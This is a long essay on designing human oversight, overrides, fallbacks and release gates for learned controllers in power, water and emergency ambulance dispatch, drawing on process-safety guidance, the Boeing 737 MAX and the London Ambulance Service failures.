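Automation bias produces two kinds of error. People miss a problem because the system did not report it, or they follow bad advice without noticing that it is bad. CISA and its partners warn of the first kind in industrial plants, and warn that operators may lose the skill to run equipment without AI. Careful operators can make either error. If the level sensor sticks at 80%, the policy stops the pump, and an operator who looks at the same reading will agree with that decision.

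The EU project AI4REALNET, which runs from October 2023 to March 2027, is developing AI assistants for the people who run power grids, railways and air traffic. The project's *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes a proposal for grids in which an AI agent alerts the operator in advance when its confidence in an action is low. This could give the operator the minutes needed to diagnose the problem. The operator would get no such warning if the agent were confident but wrong, as it might be when a sensor is stuck.

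Slides by AI4REALNET (2026) show an alarm function next to the reinforcement learning agents in the grid assistant, and CORDIS, the EU's research database, reports demonstrations in all three sectors. A demonstration shows that the software works in a realistic setting, but testing whether operators catch its mistakes would require trials in which the AI is sometimes wrong and the same operators also work without it for comparison.

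### What an operator's response is worth

Process engineers have long had to estimate how reliably operators respond to alarms, because they count that response as one of the layers that protect a plant. According to *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, engineers typically assume that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action one time in ten. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training may reduce this to one time in 100.

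According to HSE's guidance for inspectors, *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, an ordinary alarm with a human response can reduce risk by a factor of up to ten. Under this guidance, a company that claims a greater reduction must treat the whole arrangement, including the operator, as a safety instrumented system.

The factor of ten isn't automatic. The Process Safety Leadership Group expects companies to address these conditions:

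- The operating instructions give the correct response, and operators practise it well.
- The alarm's sensor is independent of whatever caused the problem and of the other layers of protection.
- The operator's means of acting, such as a valve, is independent in the same way.
- An operator is always present and available.
- The alarm has high priority, indicates the hazard clearly, and stands out from other alarms.
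- The operator can observe, diagnose, plan and act before the process passes the point of no return.

If the alarm does not form a complete and independent layer, the group's simplest advice is to claim no credit for it. Process Improvement Institute (2026), a consultancy, describes a site that draws liquid from several storage spheres, where the hazard is that operators fail to switch away from a sphere that is running low. The institute gives no credit to the alarm on the ordinary level gauge, because that gauge is part of the cause. It says an alarm on the separate safety system's gauge, which leaves operators more than 60 minutes to switch, could receive credit, and it recommends written guidance on how to respond.

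If the safety case relies on an operator to supervise a learned controller, and an accident begins because that operator missed something, the company may not be able to count the same person's response to a later alarm as a separate layer of protection, because a separate layer must be independent of the error that started the accident.

The sources differ on how much time an operator needs. *Saved by the Bell* (2009), from the safety consultancy exida, credits a normal response only if a trained operator has more than 20 minutes and always monitors the process. It also mentions a company that gives no credit for less than ten minutes. The Process Safety Leadership Group works through examples with response times of five and ten minutes. In the ten-minute example, the company timed its own emergency exercises and chose a cautious figure for all its tanks. Ten minutes measured this way is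 better evidence than an assumed 20, but the exercises have to include inexperienced staff and difficult night shifts.

The Process Safety Leadership Group and exida disagree about highly practised operator responses. exida's table allows a failure rate of one in 100, which corresponds to SIL 2, although exida says plants rarely achieve the conditions for it. The Process Safety Leadership Group says no function that includes an operator response can claim SIL 2 or higher. The Group's position is safer for learned controllers, since operators who seldom intervene get little practice. Logerot, in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, questions whether companies do enough to ensure even the ordinary 90% success rate.

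Too many alarms can cancel the safety credit for operator response. exida reports targets from the alarm standard ISA-18.2 of about six alarms an hour for each operator, with a manageable maximum of 12. Fewer than 1% of ten-minute periods should contain more than ten alarms. A control room that gets five alarms an hour could reach ten an hour if it installed ten learned controllers that each raised a low-confidence alarm every two hours.

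An average alarm rate also doesn't show how quickly alarms arrive at the worst moments. Before the 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales, operators received 275 alarms in 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to diagnose a fault. A company should therefore check how many alarms its operators would get during the accident it wants them to prevent.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

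Boeing's 737 MAX had a function called MCAS, conventional software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched too steeply into the oncoming air. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigator, the NTSB, explains that Boeing rated unintended activation as "major", two grades below catastrophic. That rating depended on the assumption that pilots would readily recognise the problem, act immediately and follow a memorised procedure.

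Boeing tested how pilots would respond in a simulator by moving the tail surface as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the sensor fault that could trigger MCAS. In the real aircraft, that fault also shook the captain's control column and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The test pilots therefore had a much easier diagnosis to make than the airline pilots.

According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to the fault in a simulator, and called the condition "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assumed four seconds. CBS News reports that the test data dated from 2012 and that six internal reports noted the result, but Boeing never told the regulator or its customers.

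Three crews encountered the fault in flight, with different results. Two of them flew the same Lion Air aircraft in October 2018. On the earlier flight, the captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the automatic control, and the crew finished the flight with manual trim. The next crew countered more than 20 nose-down movements in six minutes but did not fully counter the last few, and all 189 people on board died. The crew reacted to each movement without identifying the cause in time.

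The Ethiopian Airlines crew in March 2019 identified the cutout switches, and the flight data suggest that the crew used them. But the switches also disconnected the pilots' electric trim, which was the easiest way to undo what MCAS had done. The crew had to keep pulling back to hold the aircraft level. The data indicate that the switches were no longer in the cutout position about 32 seconds before impact. MCAS soon pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died.

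The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and that the regulator develop validated ways to test assumptions about pilots. A water company can do the same on a smaller scale. If only the pump stops in a drill, the company learns little about how operators would handle a power cut that stops the pump, freezes a sensor and sets off 40 alarms.

### Consent, veto and stop

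Designers can give a person control at different points, and the choice matters most when nobody responds.

| Form of override | If nobody responds | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Consent before each action | Nothing happens. | Slow decisions, where waiting does no harm |
| Veto within a time limit | The action goes ahead. | Actions that people can easily reverse |
| Stop at any moment | The policy carries on. | Continuous control, with a fallback ready |

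Requiring consent keeps operators involved in choosing, which may help them take over later. It becomes a formality if the requests arrive too fast, as they would from the cooling policy in the Chinese data centre. Even at a manageable rate, checking requests adds to the operators' work. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer advice made overall performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

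If a controller acts unless the operator vetoes the action, silence may mean that the operator agrees, is away from the desk or is dealing with another alarm. The time limit has to be long enough for the operator to notice the proposal, understand it and decide. If that takes four minutes, a 30-second limit offers no protection. A veto is also a poor choice for actions that cannot be undone, such as releasing untreated water into a river.

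A stop control should disconnect the learned policy and leave everything else working. The 737 MAX switches show the danger of a stop control that also disables other functions. If the button that disconnects a learned pump controller also disables remote control of the pump, an operator may have to drive to the pumping station while the tank empties.

Designers also have to decide whether the operator or the controller has priority when they conflict. On the 737 MAX, pilots could interrupt MCAS with their trim switches, but it could act again five seconds later if the sensor reading stayed high. Once overridden, a learned controller should stay disconnected until a person deliberately gives it back control. The operator may forget to do so, but a regular reminder can prevent this while leaving the decision to them.

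A sensible order of authority puts the person above the policy, with the separate protection system still above both.

### When the override is the mistake

People can also make matters worse by overriding a controller that was right. exida notes that operators at Milford Haven abandoned their control system during the upset that led to the explosion. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to keep the operators from switching it to manual. At Yokkaichi, the tower stayed within specification while operators were asking to stop the policy.

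Let p be the share of the policy's decisions that are harmful, c the chance that a person catches a harmful one, and w the chance that the person wrongly rejects a good one. If H is the harm that a correct rejection prevents and h is the harm that a wrong one causes, human review is worthwhile when

$$p\,c\,H > (1-p)\,w\,h$$

Suppose one decision in 1,000 is harmful, and reviewers catch 60% of those but also reject 2% of the good ones. In 100,000 decisions, they stop 60 harmful ones and reject 1,998 good ones, so 97% of their overrides are wrong. The review still reduces harm if a harmful decision does more than 33 times as much damage as a needless override.

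For the town's pump, a needless override is likely to do less harm than a missed one. A needless override costs a few euros of electricity while the conventional controller runs, but a correct one may save the water needed for a fire. In ambulance dispatch, the two errors can be about equally harmful, since a patient may wait longer whether the dispatcher wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects a recommendation. The company then needs evidence that its staff can tell good recommendations from bad ones.

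Human review becomes harder to justify as the learned policy improves. If retraining cuts harmful decisions to one in 10,000 and the reviewers' error rates stay the same, a harmful decision must do more than 333 times as much damage as a needless override for the review to be worthwhile. The company could then ask people to review only unusual or high-stakes decisions. It should also keep the runtime monitor active while a person is in control, since people make mistakes too.

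### Drills, staffing and logs

A company that claims its operators succeed nine times in ten should be able to show it. By the same reasoning as for failure-free operating hours, it would need 29 successful drills in a row to be 95% confident that its operators fail less than 10% of the time. At one drill a month, that would take almost two and a half years. Five crews that each drill monthly could complete 29 drills in six months, but a weak crew might not be noticeable in their combined record.

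Drills should be unannounced where that is safe, and should start from the conditions the policy actually creates. Some should require participants to stop a failing policy, and others to leave alone a policy that is behaving oddly but safely. Otherwise participants learn to expect that every drill ends with stopping the policy. Errors should be planted only in a simulator, since Bainbridge warned that artificially raising the failure rate of a live system would destroy operators' trust in it.

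Bainbridge suggested that operators preserve their manual skill by controlling the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or by practising on a simulator if that is impractical. Operators can learn the basic behaviour of a plant on a very simple simulator, but they need a realistic one to develop fast, accurate reactions. For the water company, an hour of manual pumping each shift would slightly reduce efficiency. The practice would matter most some years after installation, when the staff who once ran the plant by hand have retired. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators rarely intervene.

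A company has to staff for the worst hour. One person may comfortably supervise five pumping stations if each needs 11 minutes of attention once a month. But a regional power cut can affect all five at once, and the last station would wait 44 minutes for attention. If its tank cannot last that long, the company needs more staff, larger reserves or an automatic fallback.

Data from override logs can replace many of the assumptions in these calculations. For each intervention, the company should record when the problem began, when the alarm sounded, when the operator first acted, what the policy proposed, what the operator did instead, and what happened next. It should also sample the recommendations that operators accepted, because an override log omits bad advice that nobody challenged.

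If managers reprimand operators for every needless stop, the operators will hesitate before a necessary one. If engineers treat every override as correct when they retrain the policy, the new version will learn the operators' mistakes along with their good decisions. Someone who understands the plant should first judge which overrides were right, based on what the operator could have known at the time.

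## Assuring learned systems in emergency logistics

Emergency logistics means deciding where crews, vehicles and supplies go during and after an emergency. A plant operator can often stop the process and investigate, but an emergency service has to keep responding. For example, a dispatcher who rejects a learned policy's recommendation still has to send an ambulance. Emergency services also have the least data about the most severe emergencies.

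### What researchers have tested

Researchers have trained policies for several of these decisions. Sivagnanam, Pettet and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Coordination for Emergency Responder Stationing*, trained a policy to move idle ambulances between waiting stations in a simulation of Nashville. *Optimization-Augmented Machine Learning for Vehicle Operations in Emergency Medical Services* also covers which ambulance to send. Amani, Ardali and Kargarian (2026), in *Event-Driven Deep RL Dispatcher for Post-Storm Distribution System Restoration*, trained a policy to send repair crews to damaged power lines.

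Two randomised trials evaluated learned tools in working dispatch centres. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that ranks waiting patients by risk. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested one that warns the dispatcher of a likely cardiac arrest during the call. Neither tool was trained with reinforcement learning, and neither could move an ambulance by itself.

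| Study | Data | Baseline | Result | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sivagnanam and colleagues | Ten 11-day sequences of calls in Nashville, 26 ambulances | A planner that searches for three minutes before each decision | Average response 5 seconds shorter; each decision takes 0.22 seconds | Simulated |
| *Optimization-Augmented Machine Learning* | San Francisco 911 calls | Fixed rules used in practice | Mean response time up to 30% shorter | Simulated |
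| Amani and colleagues | 300 artificial storms on two test grids | A conventional optimiser; a simple priority rule | Median of 28 MWh not supplied, against 30 and 44 | Simulated |
| Spangler and colleagues | 1,245 shortages of ambulances in two Swedish regions | Dispatchers without the tool | Sickest patient served first in 68.3% of cases, against 62.5% | Fielded |
| Blomberg and colleagues | 654 patients in Copenhagen | Dispatchers without the alert | Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of cardiac arrests, against 90.5% (not significant) | Fielded |

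The Nashville gain is under 2% of an average response time of about 4.8 minutes. Faster planning may be the greater benefit, because a district can lack cover while the older planner is still calculating. But the simulator assumed every patient needs exactly 20 minutes of treatment on scene, and the test calls came from the same historical pattern as the training calls.

In the San Francisco study, the policy learned to imitate an optimiser that knew every future call. The optimiser gives assessors the best achievable result for each past day, a benchmark that most learned controllers lack. The 30% figure is harder to apply to a real service. When no ambulance is free, the simulated calls wait in order of arrival, so a cardiac arrest can wait behind a sprained ankle. The score is the mean response time, which counts both calls equally.

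In the storm study, the learned policy barely beat the optimiser, and the difference was small compared with the variation between storms. The policy answers in 8 milliseconds and the optimiser in about 30 seconds, but that delay hardly matters to a crew that will spend hours on a repair. According to the paper's abstract, the policy required less travel than the optimiser, but the median distance in the results was 410 kilometres for the policy and 395 for the optimiser. The case for learned policies is stronger on large networks, where optimisers slow down. *Learning Optimal Crew Dispatch for Grid Restoration Following an Earthquake* (2025) reports much faster restoration in a case study with 2,869 network nodes.

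Most research on relief supplies also relies on simulation. *Recent Advances in Disaster Emergency Response Planning* (2025) describes policies that weigh delivery costs against penalties for leaving people without supplies. One policy came close to the best solution in a case study of Typhoon Mangkhut's 2018 storm surge. According to *Designing an efficient and equitable humanitarian supply chain dynamically via reinforcement learning* (2025), humanitarian supply chains seldom use machine learning in practice.

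### What the two field trials add

The Swedish trial covered moments when one ambulance came free while at least two low-priority patients were waiting. A random choice would have picked the sickest patient, as measured by vital signs, 55.7% of the time. Dispatchers beat chance by about 7 percentage points without the tool and by nearly 13 with it.

This evidence has several weaknesses. The researchers stopped the trial before reaching the planned 1,500 cases so that it could go into a doctoral thesis. They report that whether the main result is significant can depend on the random seed used to fill in missing data. They also suspect that some dispatchers repeated the randomisation when the tool stayed hidden. They froze the model at the start but later retrained it twice, so the result covers three versions.

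Dispatchers overrode the tool's choice in 19% of cases. If they had always followed it, the sickest patient would have been ranked first 72.2% of the time, so their overrides made the ranking worse on average. A label showing whether the model was confident barely changed how often they agreed with it.

In Copenhagen, the model was down so often that it processed only 75% of the calls. This did little harm because dispatchers were already doing the whole job. The same outages would do more harm in a centre that had come to depend on the alerts. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reports that fewer than one in five of the model's alerts were correct.

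Their review covers 18 studies published since 2021. Eleven developed a model from past records, but none of these tested its model on independent data from elsewhere. None of the 18 used reinforcement learning, although the review excluded conference papers, where much of that work appears. Nobody has yet shown in a field trial that a policy trained by reinforcement learning dispatches or positions ambulances safely.

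### What dispatch centres use now

The tools American centres have installed mostly handle calls. An AI call taker in Lake County, Indiana, handled more than 35,000 calls within months, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* (2026). A regional centre in Massachusetts planned to phase in a similar tool that works in several languages, according to Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026).

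Even routine tools can affect who gets an ambulance. New Orleans uses AI to screen some duplicate calls about vehicle crashes when no human call taker is free, according to TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026). If such a tool misclassifies a report of a second crash on the same road as a repeat of the first, responders may not be sent to the second. The hazard analysis for a routine tool should start with the emergency calls it could wrongly screen out.

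Language models can also help make the decision itself, though researchers have not yet tested this in live operations. Lee and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4o Mini, a small model that newer ones have long since surpassed, agreed with paramedics on the most urgent request 76.5% of the time, and 93.8% of the time when the paramedics were unanimous. In *DispatchMAS* (2026), language models played both the caller and the dispatcher, and physicians judged the advice appropriate in 91 of 100 simulated calls. Such simulations leave out some difficulties of real calls, such as callers hanging up or shouting over a siren.

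The public may not know that emergency services are using AI tools, and people who don't know about a tool cannot report that it failed them. EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026), for example, says that Seattle's fire department analysed medical calls with AI for more than two years.

### Disasters that the training data lacks

A large city produces plenty of data on ordinary nights but almost none on earthquakes, so researchers use simulated disasters. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Drone Route Optimization in Post-Disaster Road Assessment*, Gong, Sheu and colleagues (2025) generated artificial road networks because too few real ones were available for training. Amani and colleagues generated hurricanes of categories 2 to 4, with floods, and made neighbouring equipment likely to fail together. This design is sensible, but good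 results on 300 such storms don't show how a policy would perform in a category 5 hurricane or an ice storm. The earthquake study combines its probable outcomes into a single damage map, which may obscure the unusual pattern that would cause the policy to fail.

During a disaster, the data that reaches the policy also gets worse. If the computer has the right position and status for each of 26 ambulances 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, all 26 records are right only 59% of the time. The policy therefore has to work routinely with partly wrong data, and testers should deliberately corrupt the data before they measure the policy's performance.

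Missing reports are harder to handle than wrong ones. A district that sends no damage reports may be unharmed, or its phones may be dead. A policy that treats reports as a measure of need will send crews to places that can still call. In the storm simulator, the rate at which reports arrive depends on the time but not on the area, so the policy never has to learn to distinguish an unharmed district from one that can't call. Part of the remedy is to have someone drive to the district and check it after a fixed period of silence.

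### Areas that lose while the average improves

Suppose 90% of a city's calls come from the centre, where an ambulance takes 8 minutes on average, and 10% come from outlying districts, where it takes 12. The mean is 8.4 minutes. Keeping more ambulances in the centre changes the times to 7 and 16 minutes. The mean falls to 7.9, so training a policy to minimise it will favour this arrangement, although people in the outlying districts wait four minutes longer.

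Power restoration has the same problem. Amani and colleagues' reward subtracts points for energy not supplied and for distance travelled. This puts remote villages at a disadvantage, because they use little power and lie far from the depot. The reward includes a bonus for clinics, water pumps and shelters, but this helps only villages that have at least one of these facilities.

A limit for each area, for example that no district's share of late responses may rise by more than two percentage points, is a more practical target than equal response times everywhere. Equalising times could slow help to the centre, where most patients are. The figure is a political choice about whose risk may increase, so the public body that funds the service should set it, not the developers. The Swedish trial can't inform that choice, because dispatchers excluded cases in which the patients' locations affected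 the decision.

### London, October 1992

The London Ambulance Service's experience shows the risk of letting a dispatch system take over too much at once. Its new system was conventional software with no learned components, but it did much the same job as a learned dispatch policy. It tracked the ambulances, chose one for each call and transmitted the order. The official account is South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993).

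For months, staff had used the system with paper printouts and corrected its choices by hand. On 26 October, managers removed both safeguards by taking away the paper and telling staff to use only the ambulances that the system proposed. They also rearranged the control room, merged three divisions into one for the whole of London, and asked for as little voice radio as possible, though crews had been using it to sort out wrong orders. Earlier use therefore gave little evidence of how the system would perform without these corrections.

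At seven in the morning the load was light and staff kept up. As calls increased, the system lost track of more ambulances because of radio black spots and because some crews pressed the wrong status button or took a different vehicle. It then sent two ambulances to some incidents, and sent distant ambulances to others when closer ones were free. Each problem produced an error message. The messages slowed the system, and unread ones scrolled off the top of the screen. Somebody once cleared the message queue to speed up the system, which probably left more incidents without an ambulance.

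The service's managers blamed heavy demand, but ambulances carried fewer patients on those two days than on an average day that month. Much of the extra load came from patients who rang again to ask where the ambulance was. If each call leads on average to q further calls, N emergencies produce

$$\frac{N}{1-q}$$

calls in total. With q at 0.5 the control room gets twice as many calls as there are emergencies, and with q at 0.8 it gets five times as many. The average time to answer the phone peaked at around ten minutes. A simulator that replays a fixed list of past calls cannot reproduce this, because its callers never ring back. Testers of an ambulance policy need simulated patients who do.

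The service returned to its semi-manual method on the second afternoon. Eight days later, shortly after two in the morning, the system froze. A programmer had left in code that used up a little memory each time the system sent out a vehicle, and after three weeks the memory ran out. The standby computer did not take over, and there was no record of anyone testing it for the way staff were then using the system. Staff switched to paper, and disruption was slight because few calls come in at that hour. When the inquiry reported, no coroner had concluded that a late ambulance caused a death.

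The service had gone live with 81 known faults outstanding, two of them classed as severe under its own rules. The inquiry team recommended introducing any successor system in steps. The software would first suggest ambulances to human dispatchers. Later, call takers could send an ambulance directly, but only if the suggestion was sensible, for instance if the ambulance was within ten minutes of the patient.

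### Continuing after a failure

An ambulance service needs to be fail-operational, which means that it keeps working after a failure, though with reduced performance. Aircraft designers take this approach because an airliner over an ocean cannot safely shut down. They aim to keep it flying well enough to land. A chemical plant can instead be fail-safe, with a protection system that closes a valve and keeps it closed.

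The fallback also has to be simple, because it will run when other things have already gone wrong. For ambulances, the obvious choice is the rule many services already use, which is to send the nearest available vehicle and return each one to its home station afterwards. A small program can apply this rule, and dispatchers can apply it with cards and a radio if the program fails too. The program should run on a separate computer from the learned policy and use a separate data feed.

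A simple fallback rule performs worse than the learned policy, and the service should know in advance by how much. In the storm study, repairing the most valuable line first left 57% more energy unsupplied than the learned policy did and took an hour longer to restore nearly all the critical sites. In that case, the conventional optimiser would be a better first fallback, with the simple rule as the second.

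London's later experience shows that a practised fallback can still be too slow. According to the London Ambulance Service's *Report on the New Year's Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017), the dispatch system failed half an hour after midnight on the busiest night of the year. Staff had trained regularly on the paper backup system, but it could not keep up. Neighbouring services were busy too, and other agencies had to answer 494 calls. One patient who died may have received treatment late. In April the service used the same paper system overnight and into the early afternoon with no measurable delays.

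The difference was load. Between midnight and six, London normally gets 700 to 800 calls, but at New Year it gets more than 2,500, or about 420 an hour. Let λ be the number of calls an hour, μ_f the number the fallback can handle and μ the number the normal system can handle. An outage of t hours leaves a backlog B, which then takes some time to clear:

$$B = (\lambda - \mu_f)\,t, \qquad t_{\text{clear}} = \frac{B}{\mu - \lambda}$$

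Suppose staff can handle 250 calls an hour on paper and 500 with the computer, and 420 calls arrive each hour. After a 90-minute outage, 255 calls are waiting, and clearing them takes more than three hours once the computer returns. In the real outage, the system was available again within 90 minutes, but full recovery took another four hours, partly because staff had to enter the paper records. A drill held when demand was low would not have revealed the backlog or the slow recovery.

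The service also had ten unplanned outages between December 2013 and November 2016, which is often enough to plan for. Most caused no reported harm, but a learned policy would add another component that can fail.

The fallback also has to start with the ambulances wherever the learned policy left them, which may be in unusual places. The average drive between stations in Nashville is about 15 minutes, so sending them back to their home stations leaves the city poorly covered for a while. It is safer to leave the vehicles where they are, dispatch the nearest one to each call, and send each home only after its next patient.

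Sending a spare vehicle is another way to keep operating after a failure. *Selective Ambulance Dispatch Under Contextual Travel-Time Uncertainty* (2026), a study with Hong Kong's fire service, uses learned travel times to decide when a cardiac arrest justifies a second ambulance on a different route. Always sending two ambulances protects against traffic jams but uses up the fleet. In tests on past records and in simulation, the selective method balanced protection against fleet use better than the alternatives, though a service could not spare many extra vehicles in a disaster.

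### Release gates for an ambulance policy

In a hypothetical city with 40 life-threatening calls a day, 5% of responses are late. The ambulance service wants a policy that tells idle ambulances where to wait and recommends which one to send. It could release the policy through seven gates. "Required" marks anything the EU's AI Act makes mandatory for high-risk systems once those duties apply, and "proposed" marks anything the Act does not prescribe.

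| Gate | Evidence needed | Who decides | Go back if | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limits | Hazard analysis with dispatchers and crews; a maximum share of late responses for the city and each area | Medical director; funding body for the area limits | A new hazard appears, or the city's hospitals or roads change | Risk analysis and thresholds required; area limits proposed |
| 2. Simulation | The policy meets every limit with wrong positions, lost radio contact and repeat callers | A safety reviewer from outside the project | The policy fails a limit, or developers retrain it | Testing required; outside reviewer proposed |
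| 3. Fallback drill | Staff run the simple rule, then paper, at the busiest load on record | Head of the control room | The backlog exceeds the agreed maximum | Stop procedure required; full-load drill proposed |
| 4. Shadow running | Weeks of live data without control; few outages or impossible recommendations | Head of the control room | Data or the model is missing too often | Proposed |
| 5. Advice | A randomised trial in which dispatchers make every choice | Medical director, advised by an independent committee | Late responses reach the stopping limit | Human oversight and monitoring required; trial proposed |
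| 6. Automatic repositioning | The trial's result; idle ambulances move without approval, but dispatchers still choose which to send | The service's board | Any area loses cover for longer than agreed | Human oversight required; separate gate proposed |
| 7. Routine use | Weekly results by area; repeated drills | The service's board, each year | The policy presents a risk, or leaves its operating domain | Monitoring and suspension required; yearly decision proposed |

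The fallback drill comes before the policy receives live data, because every later gate depends on being able to return to the fallback. Automatic repositioning comes before automatic dispatch because a badly placed idle ambulance is easier to correct than one already on its way to the wrong patient. This sequence ends before automatic dispatch.

Moving a learned policy to the next stage of deployment needs a senior decision, but the supervisor on duty must be able to return it to the previous stage alone, at any hour. How readily they should do so depends on how much the policy helps. If it saves five seconds a call, the service loses little when a supervisor who suspects a fault switches it off.

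Rollback also has to involve more than retraining the policy. In Nashville, training for a district with nine or more stations took up to 14 days. A retrained policy then returns to the second gate, so the service may run on its fallback or previous policy for months.

### How long the trial must run

The service can't assign calls to the policy one at a time, because an ambulance sent to one patient is unavailable for the next. It can instead choose at random, each day, whether dispatchers see the recommendations. Suppose the policy is really no worse than current practice, so that 5% of responses are late either way. The service wants an 80% chance of ruling out a rise to 6%, and accepts a 5% chance of approving a policy that does cause such a rise. The number of calls needed in each arm is

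$$n = \frac{(z_{0.95}+z_{0.80})^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{\Delta^2} = \frac{(1.645+0.842)^2 \times 2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95}{0.01^2} \approx 5{,}900$$

Here p is the usual share of late responses, Δ is the increase in that share to rule out, and the z values come from the normal distribution. At 40 calls a day, each arm takes 147 days, for a total of 294 days.

That figure is optimistic because it treats calls as independent, although calls on the same day share the same snow and traffic. Even a correlation of 0.01 between same-day calls raises the requirement by 39%, to about 204 days in each arm. The trial would then last more than a year, and the developers must leave the policy unchanged throughout.

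A trial this long needs a rule for stopping early. Seven days of use include about 280 life-threatening calls, of which 14 (5%) normally get a late response. If the trial stops at 25 late responses in that period, a harmless policy would trigger the rule in about one week in 250, or somewhat more often because bad weather delays many calls together. A policy that doubles the share of late responses would trigger it in about three weeks out of four. The rule would seldom detect a rise to 6%, which the full trial is meant to detect.

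The trial gives much weaker evidence about each district. A district with two life-threatening calls a day contributes about 294 calls to each arm, and the smallest rise that number can rule out is from 5% to about 9.5%. Ruling out a rise to 6% would take eight years in each arm. The service can get an earlier warning by measuring cover directly, as the share of each day when at least one free ambulance could reach the district within eight minutes. Vehicle positions are available around the clock, so the service can calculate this share even when nobody calls.

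### The once-a-decade disaster

A disaster that happens on average once a decade has about an 8% chance of happening during a 294-day trial, and one disaster would prove little. A longer trial cannot fix this, so evidence about disasters has to come from limits on when and how the service uses the policy, and from the fallback.

The simplest approach is to exclude disasters from the operating domain. The service could switch to the fallback when it declares a major incident, when calls exceed twice the normal number for the hour, or when it loses track of a fifth of its ambulances. It would then have to show that the switch works and that staff can run the simple rule at that load, with help from neighbouring services that may be struggling too, but not that the policy would cope with an earthquake. With this call threshold, London would switch to the fallback every New Year's Eve, when calls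 are more than three times the normal number.

Some emergency services will want to keep using a learned dispatch policy during a disaster, when they most need good decisions. They could, for example, restrict it to ambulances that would arrive no more than two minutes after the nearest one could. Whatever the policy has learned, each patient with an ambulance available would then wait at most two minutes longer than if dispatchers had sent the nearest vehicle from the same positions. Engineers can check this rule without knowing what the next disaster will look like.

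The two-minute limit relies on travel times that floods and rubble can make wrong, so dispatchers need road reports from crews. The limit also doesn't stop the policy from emptying a district of ambulances through a series of choices that each look acceptable. A second limit could require a minimum number of ambulances in each district as long as the fleet is large enough. When there are too few for every district, the service needs an order of priority that people agreed on before the disaster. They can use replays of disasters in other cities to see what would have happened under that order.
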